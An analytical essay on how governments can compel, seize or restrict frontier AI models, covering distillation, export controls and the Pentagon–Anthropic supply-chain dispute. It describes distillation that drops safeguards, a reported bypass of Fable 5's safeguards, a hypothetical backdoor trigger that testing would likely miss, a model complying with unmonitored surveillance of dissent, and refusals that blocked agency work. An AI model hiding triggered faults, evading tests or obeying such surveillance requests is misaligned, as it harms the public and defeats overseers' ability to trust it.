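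The developer's safeguards are also unlikely to carry over. Training on a model's answers does not copy the filters that run alongside it, and a distiller can leave refusals out of the training data. Anthropic reports that in its experiments, distillation from a leading model helped another model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The company has an interest in stressing this risk, but the claim is plausible because better general reasoning helps with harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. A state that wants a model for surveillance or hacking may see the missing safeguards as an advantage.

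Unlike a thief with the weights, a distiller needs continued access to the model, and has to start collecting outputs again when a better model appears. The developer can make distillation harder without catching every account. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that it considered less protected.

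Limiting who can use a model seems to work even better. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the general public. A rival state that wanted either model would have to steal the weights or get access through an approved customer.

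## Legal powers to seize a model or restrict its movement

A home state rarely needs to steal a model, because its laws already apply to the developer's staff, offices and bank accounts. It can order the developer to supply the model, force it to sell the weights, or forbid it to send them abroad. No American court has decided whether the government can force a developer to hand over weights. In June 2026, an export-control letter from the US Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models off the market within five hours.

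### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The main American law for directing private companies is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein analysed what the Act might allow.

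The government mostly uses the Defense Production Act to place priority orders, which a supplier must fill before its other orders. Suppose a developer's chips can produce 10 million tokens a second and its customers have booked 9 million. If the Pentagon places a priority order for 3 million, the developer has to fill it and cut its other customers to 7 million. The Act shields the developer if those customers sue over the shortfall. The Pentagon pays for the order and gets the same hosted model as everyone else. The government regularly buys software this way, and few lawyers doubt that it can.

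The Act also gives the president broader powers to require a company to accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since, so courts have had few chances to decide how far it goes.

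Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a leading developer, but the risk of prison would matter to its executives. A developer that objected would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block the order, which a court can sometimes do within days. The powers are also temporary, though Congress has extended them many times. When Hegseth made his threat, the latest extension ran to September 2026.

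### Does the Act cover weights?

Hosted access fits easily within the Act, since running a model for a customer is a service in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the Act covers weights. It defines materials to include products, "items of supply" and technical information ancillary to their use. The government could argue that a file of weights is a product, since developers license such files and install them on customers' machines. A developer could reply that Congress meant physical goods, and that technical information counts only if it helps someone use another material.

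President Biden used a different part of the Act in 2023 to require developers to report on their training and weights. That makes it hard to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, but reporting on weights is a much smaller burden than giving them up.

It is less clear whether the government can demand something the developer does not sell. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer that sells only hosted access can argue that it does not supply its weights. OpenAI would find this harder to argue because it has already put o3 on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

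According to Baker, some federal agencies believe they can require companies to accept contracts for products the companies do not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court has applied similar reasoning in other cases under the major questions doctrine, by which it looks for clear words from Congress when an agency claims vast powers. The Court recently used this doctrine to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. In the government's favour, the Defense Production Act is plainly a law for directing the economy, and its allocation clause expressly lets the president set conditions.

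Rozenshtein considers a demand for the same model without the developer's contractual limits on its use. The government would argue that the weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The developer would argue that the limits are part of the product and that it sells nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. A demand for the weights themselves seems harder to defend, because a developer that only hosts its model would have to deliver something it has never delivered, although the file already exists.

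### An order to retrain the model

An altered model does not exist until someone trains it, so an order to retrain looks much more like a demand for a new product. But the government can point to the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of a critical technology item. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

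The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused because the FBI was asking for a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. In a parallel case in California, the FBI dropped its demand after it found someone else who could open the phone. This fits Schelling's distinction between making someone give you what you want and taking it yourself.

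A developer could also object on First Amendment free speech grounds. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, an order to remove its refusals would make the developer express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

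If the government had the weights, it might be able to avoid the compelled-speech issue, because its own engineers or a willing contractor could retrain the model and the developer would not have to express anything. A legal way to obtain the weights would therefore be more useful to the government than a power to direct the developer's staff.

### Compulsory purchase

The government could try to take a copy of the weights as property and pay for it. The Fifth Amendment allows it to take private property for public use only with "just compensation". The requirement usually concerns land, but the Supreme Court applied it to raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015).

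Weights probably count as property even if copyright does not protect them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's secret data about its pesticides could be property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing or using it. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so sharing it can destroy that value even though the owner still has the data. Copying a model's weights can likewise destroy their value to the developer, even though the developer still has them.

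The president also needs a law that authorises the taking. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. The Court noted that two existing laws allowed seizures under conditions Truman had not met. One was the Defense Production Act, which then let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The other, a law on military conscription, still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. Nobody has tested whether this law covers AI models as goods or data centres as plants.

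A law passed by Congress lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can sue only for money. But that law does not cover trade secrets, and a right to use a work does not oblige anyone to deliver a file.

If a taking were lawful, a court would have to price it. The usual measure for a partial taking is

compensation = V_before − V_after

where each V is what a willing buyer would pay for the developer's rights in the model, before and after the taking. Suppose a buyer would have paid $2 billion. The government makes a copy for its own closed network, and the developer loses a licence that it could have sold to the government for $150 million. The rights are now worth $1.85 billion, so the government owes $150 million. If it also gives copies to contractors that compete with the developer, and the rights fall to $1.2 billion, it owes $800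 million. Courts look at what the owner lost and ignore what the taker gained, so the bill would be the same if the model saved the Pentagon $5 billion.

These sums would not deter a determined government, since $800 million is less than a thousandth of annual US defence spending. The lack of a clear law is the bigger obstacle.

### How export control applies to weights

Export controls let the state decide who else may have a copy of a model, which limits the developer's ability to move its own product, but they do not give the state a copy. Under American law, sending controlled technology abroad is an export, even if a company sends it over the internet to its own office there. Releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export.

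In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that generally required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models that anyone could download. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation.

Thirteen months later the same administration went further than the Biden rule. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the company had launched both models only days before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific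 details of the government's concern.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, those safeguards were meant to limit its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow.

Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. A hosted service can estimate where a user is connecting from, but it cannot distinguish a German engineer in San Francisco from an American at the next desk. Checking every user's citizenship would have taken far longer than an evening. Mistakes could also lead to severe penalties, since a wilful breach of American export law can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

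The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never sent one that covered every foreigner. A company has limited grounds to challenge such a letter, because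 the Act exempts these decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review of government agencies. It would mainly have to argue that the letter was unconstitutional or that the department had exceeded its powers.

### How the models came back

The administration first let a few approved customers use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any more for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", including deemed exports (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, according to Addington's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

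Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, so the government's threat had achieved something. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) instead presents the reversal as a sign of weakness, since customers could find comparable abilities elsewhere. Both accounts are probably partly true. The ban was hurting American customers as well as foreign ones, and Anthropic's concession gave officials a good reason to end it.

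The order worked well because Anthropic was hosting both models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at certain chokepoints.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing by request

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

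There was no known order this time, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to treat a request as a threat. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the delay as evidence that the government was not merely singling out Anthropic.

Officially, there is no licensing system. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for reviewing leading models and expressly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that the secret framework, the June directive and the GPT-5.6 delay together amount to licensing. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous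 model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to any host state that relies on an American developer, because the state cannot tell whether the developer is free to promise it anything.

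The informal approach gives the administration a legal advantage. Courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute, according to Just Security, but they have nothing to review when a developer agrees to a request.

Requiring a formal licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government tried to control exports of encryption software, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. The case for protecting weights is weaker because nobody writes them and hardly anyone can read them, whereas programmers write source code for other programmers to read. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

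### China's draft export controls

China proposed a more detailed system on 16 October 2026, when the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published a draft for comment until 15 November. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The government would ban exports of some and require licences for the rest.

The banned items include AI that generates and mutates malicious code and the core technology of models trained on what China classes as core national data. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) also lists agents designed for national defence and critical infrastructure.

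For other large models, the draft requires a licence to export the core technology if the model has at least 2 trillion weights, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The journalist Rong Zhihui lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above 2 trillion weights, and says DeepSeek's larger V4 model, with 1.6 trillion, would still meet the ranking test (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*).

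The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption covers DeepSeek-V4 and the published version of Kimi K3, but not ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has not released. China gives up little by exempting published models, since it could not recall the copies anyway. Publishing a new restricted model would still count as an export. The government promises automatic licences, which it expects to grant almost as soon as a company applies. But because companies must apply first, officials would learn of a release before it happens, while they could still stop it.

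The draft also does not cover hosted access. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson explained that the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. That includes installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company that puts the model in its own cloud abroad would need a licence, but could get one automatically. The spokesperson was discussing restricted models, so banned models may not get the same treatment.

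| | Sending weights abroad | Foreigners' hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn | Licence generally required above 10²⁶ operations | Allowed | Exempt |
| US directive of June 2026, lifted after 18 days | Barred if it gave foreign nationals access | Barred, even inside the United States | Not relevant, as Anthropic had published neither model |
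| China's draft of October 2026 | Licence required for restricted models, but automatic for the developer's own cloud | Allowed for restricted models | Exempt once public |

China's draft deals with who holds a copy of a model, while the American directive dealt with who could use it. The Chinese approach suits a government that wants its companies to sell abroad without giving away their technology. The American directive was aimed at misuse, for which a hosted model can be as useful as a copy. China may also restrict use. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

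### Can a developer escape by moving its weights abroad?

Between the Commerce Department's letter and the shutdown, Anthropic had time to send a file the size of Kimi K3 over a 10-gigabit link about 13 times. But sending its weights after the letter arrived could have been a crime if foreign nationals then had access to the copy. A developer therefore has to move its weights before the government restricts them, and the government can write such a letter in an afternoon.

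Moving the weights earlier might not help much either, because American export law can still apply to a controlled item after it leaves the country, which is why Lutnick's letter mentioned re-exports. Training the model abroad would not fully remove this risk, since the withdrawn rule of January 2025 would have covered some weights trained in other countries on American chips.

Storing the weights abroad does little to stop a developer's home state from obtaining a copy. If the developer's American staff can retrieve the file, a court with the necessary legal authority can order them to do so. American law already requires internet companies to hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it. To be safe from such an order, the developer would have to delete its American copies and give control to people whom the United States cannot reach.

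Those people would need engineers, chips and customers, and most of these would stay behind. An American developer's staff have homes and families in the United States, and citizens remain subject to some export rules wherever they live. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, so some left their jobs at Chinese companies. The data centres cannot move, and replacing them abroad means buying advanced chips whose export the United States can block. Contracts with American customers may also forbid the developer from handling their data abroad.

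If a developer managed to leave the United States, the country would become a host state to it, but an unusually powerful one, because it would still control the developer's chip supply and one of its largest markets. The new home state would also have powers to compel the developer. Relocation therefore makes most sense for a small company that moves early, before its home government takes much interest in it.

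Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, months before Meta announced that it would buy the company, but the move did not put it beyond China's reach. China began investigating the sale within two weeks of the announcement and prohibited it in April 2026. In August, Manus said that it was independent again. According to 荣, the case helped to shape the October draft. While that draft is under consideration, companies must register with the government before a foreign owner takes control of any of the listed technology.

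Manus is an imperfect test of whether weights can be moved out of a state's reach, because its product was an agent that ran largely on other companies' models. China had leverage over the company regardless of where it kept its files, because officials had barred the founders from leaving the country and the government claimed authority over technology that Manus had developed there.

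## When the state already holds a copy: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Before its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US military already had the company's Claude models on its classified networks, where Anthropic could neither monitor them nor turn them off. The Pentagon still wanted Anthropic to agree that the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws.

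Most of the undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court papers use the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, the Department of War.

### The terms on which the military got Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Officials examined the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

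Anthropic restricts its commercial models by training them to refuse some requests, running separate safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and making customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the separate safeguard could only record a risk score for each prompt, not block it, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

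The two bans were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Department's staff typed, so it depended on the Department and on the partners whose platforms carried Claude to keep to the policy. The partners had agreed to it.

The Department may also have held the weights partly through contractors. In a deployment, Anthropic only provided the model, either to the Department or to a main defence contractor, so some copies may have been with companies that had their own business with Anthropic to protect. At Los Alamos, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 ran on the laboratory's own supercomputer.

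### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's platforms. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

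Amodei based his case partly on reliability, writing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address. He also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

The Department's view was that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The Department also had a practical complaint. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that officials who wanted an exception to one of the bans would have to call the company for permission in real time. This offered some flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation might not be able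 to wait for an answer.

Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis company, about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's worry that Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

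On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Department had many other suppliers. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, a use of that law that no court has tested.

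Lin thought these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A military can reasonably worry about depending on a supplier because its product is so useful, but the label implied a fear of sabotage. A government with that fear would probably not want to force the company to keep supplying it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label. He added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep providing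 its services to the Department for up to six months.

Anthropic therefore had to keep serving a customer that had just called it a national security risk. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael set out the official case for the label in a four-page memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He said the company could alter the model's guardrails and weights, and that the model might "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data.

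Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. They explained that a deployed model's weights stay fixed after training. Anthropic cannot reach the Department's machines to read prompts, edit the weights or shut the model down. It also cannot send a small update the way a maker of ordinary software can. To change Claude, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

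The Department and outside cloud companies test each new version before it goes into operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. By this account, Anthropic can shape Claude as much as it likes before delivery but has no technical control afterwards.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They worried that Anthropic might poison a future version by secretly training it to fail or misbehave in certain situations.

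This was a better argument, because tests can miss a hidden fault. Suppose a developer trains a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. If testers try 100,000 ordinary prompts, they have about a 90 per cent chance (0.999999^100,000) of never using the phrase. Better testers would search for likely triggers, but they could not try every possible trigger.

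Lin answered that the government had given no evidence that the Department's tests were inadequate. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A rival developer could hide a fault in the same way, so the government's case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company. Lin found no specific reason to believe that Anthropic had interfered with military operations or planned to.

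### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws with similar wording. Anthropic had to challenge each use of the label separately, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under the newer law.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 (the 2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
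| What the law guards against | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious insertion, data extraction, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the label | 8 April: the court leaves the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin finds the label unlawful | 25 September: the court upholds the label by 2 votes to 1 |

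Lin's injunction of 26 March also blocked the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she pointed out that Hegseth's ban would have barred a company from defence contracting if it used Claude for its customer-service chatbot. She did not require the Department to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of courts managing how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The label still kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported, but they could use the models for other business.

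In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as sabotage, so it did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on its contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires, including explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work. Lin found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

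### The majority's "trapped in amber" argument

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, which had refused tasks from government users more than once. Katsas held that such training can amount to "manipulating" a product to deny its function even when the developer means well, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

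Anthropic had argued that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude through the training of each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A static copy is safe from later interference, but it falls behind as other models improve. To keep up, the Department would have to install new versions, each with whatever restrictions Anthropic had trained into it.

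The judges had made a similar point at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

The evidence that trained restrictions had caused trouble was fairly weak. The government most often cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin noted that there was no indication in the record that the agency was unhappy with the result.

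The Department could also decide when to install a new version. If it disliked one, it could keep the old copy or choose another company's model. But it could not make Anthropic train a Claude with different restrictions, at least without a legal order that a court might overturn. The majority's argument is strongest here, because a customer can use good testing to find out that a new version is unsuitable, but not to produce a suitable one.

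The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic complained that the Department had given it no advance warning, but the court thought this had done no harm in the end. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind.

On free speech, the majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The timing partly supports this, because Hegseth tied the label to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

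The two courts also judged different measures. Lin considered bans covering every federal agency and contractors' unrelated business, whereas the appeals court considered only the exclusion from the Department's own supply chain. A dispute over a contract term explains that exclusion fairly well, but not why a housing agency should stop using Claude. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

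### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that the 2018 law did not cover Anthropic's conduct either. In the passages of her opinion that Bot Mutiny quotes, she interpreted "manipulate" in light of nearby phrases, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

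In its summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Henderson argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She wrote the opposite, and the summary probably omits a "not". That position would also be odd for a judge who, as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

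Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. This seems right under the majority's rule, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the rule could apply to any of them if the Department objected. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had also supported Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

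On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary. The Clearinghouse's list of court filings stops in August, so it doesn't include the request. Full appeals courts rarely grant such requests, but Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### What possession gave the Department

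The copy let the Department keep using Claude. With hosted access, Anthropic could have closed the military's accounts on the afternoon of 27 February, much as it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June. Because the copy was on the Department's networks, Anthropic could not interrupt an operation or see what it was.

The Department could probably also have broken the usage policy without Anthropic finding out. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to search a large collection of Americans' messages for signs of political dissent, and the model had complied, no filter would have blocked the search and Anthropic would have received no report. The company might have had a claim for breach of contract, but it could have brought one only after learning of the breach, perhaps from a contractor or a leak.

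Even so, the Department spent months negotiating for permission, probably in part because government lawyers and contractors generally treat contracts as binding even when nobody monitors compliance. A contractor that helped break the policy would also have risked losing Claude for its other customers. Anthropic's contracts may therefore have given it some influence over a model it could no longer control technically. This would help explain why a question to a contractor about the Maduro operation alarmed Michael so much.

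The government could have bought broader rights along with the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that the Department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems in August 2025. Within five months it was in a dispute with Anthropic over such terms. Having the weights on a government network does not determine what the government may lawfully do with them, just as having a film on disc does not give someone the right to show it in a cinema.

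Having a copy also did not change what the model would refuse to do. Lin does not suggest that the Department tried to retrain its copy, or that its contracts would have allowed it to. Michael complained that the military would have to operate a "black box", which suggests that he did not think his own engineers could easily inspect or change Claude.

The copy also did not entitle the Department to Anthropic's next model. On 7 April, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. According to news reports from around that time, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, were starting to use the model. Meanwhile, government lawyers were defending the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to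 supply the military.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform on the day of Trump's order. The federal personnel office blocked access immediately, and within a week Claude was no longer available at the Treasury. An agency that mainly uses a chatbot through a website can stop by blocking the site and giving staff a different chatbot.

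The military expected to need much longer. Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months, and in early March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. That period ended at the start of September.

Contractors that had built Claude into their own products had to do much of the work. Trade associations told Lin's court that some of their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their military contracts. They described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray", though they supported Anthropic and had an interest in stressing the disruption.

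A contractor that changes models has to check that prompts written for Claude still work, repair the software that handles the answers, and repeat its tests. Claude had also gone through security tests and evaluations before the military could use it, and a replacement would presumably need the same. Katsas referred to the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use, which suggests that Claude was used so widely that even listing the uses would be a large task.

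Still, customers could replace Anthropic's models. On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. By the time Lin issued the injunction four weeks later, one Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's order gives no figure for what the change would cost the Department, so the disruption is hard to compare with the Department's budget.

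It is also unclear how far the removal had gone by autumn. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after applying the label. But government lawyers told Lin late in her case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her injunction. The six-month period is therefore better evidence of how long officials expected the switch to take than of how long it took.

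### Did the dispute show Anthropic's leverage or its weakness?

Anthropic kept its two bans despite threats from the president and the defence secretary, and never agreed to unrestricted use. The Department wanted the company's help for six more months. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials' interest in Mythos the following month suggests that Anthropic still had something they valued.

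Refusing was still expensive. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of the pressure therefore came from the possible loss of other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The broadest part of Hegseth's ban had no legal basis, but about four weeks passed before Lin blocked it, which gave contractors time to worry.

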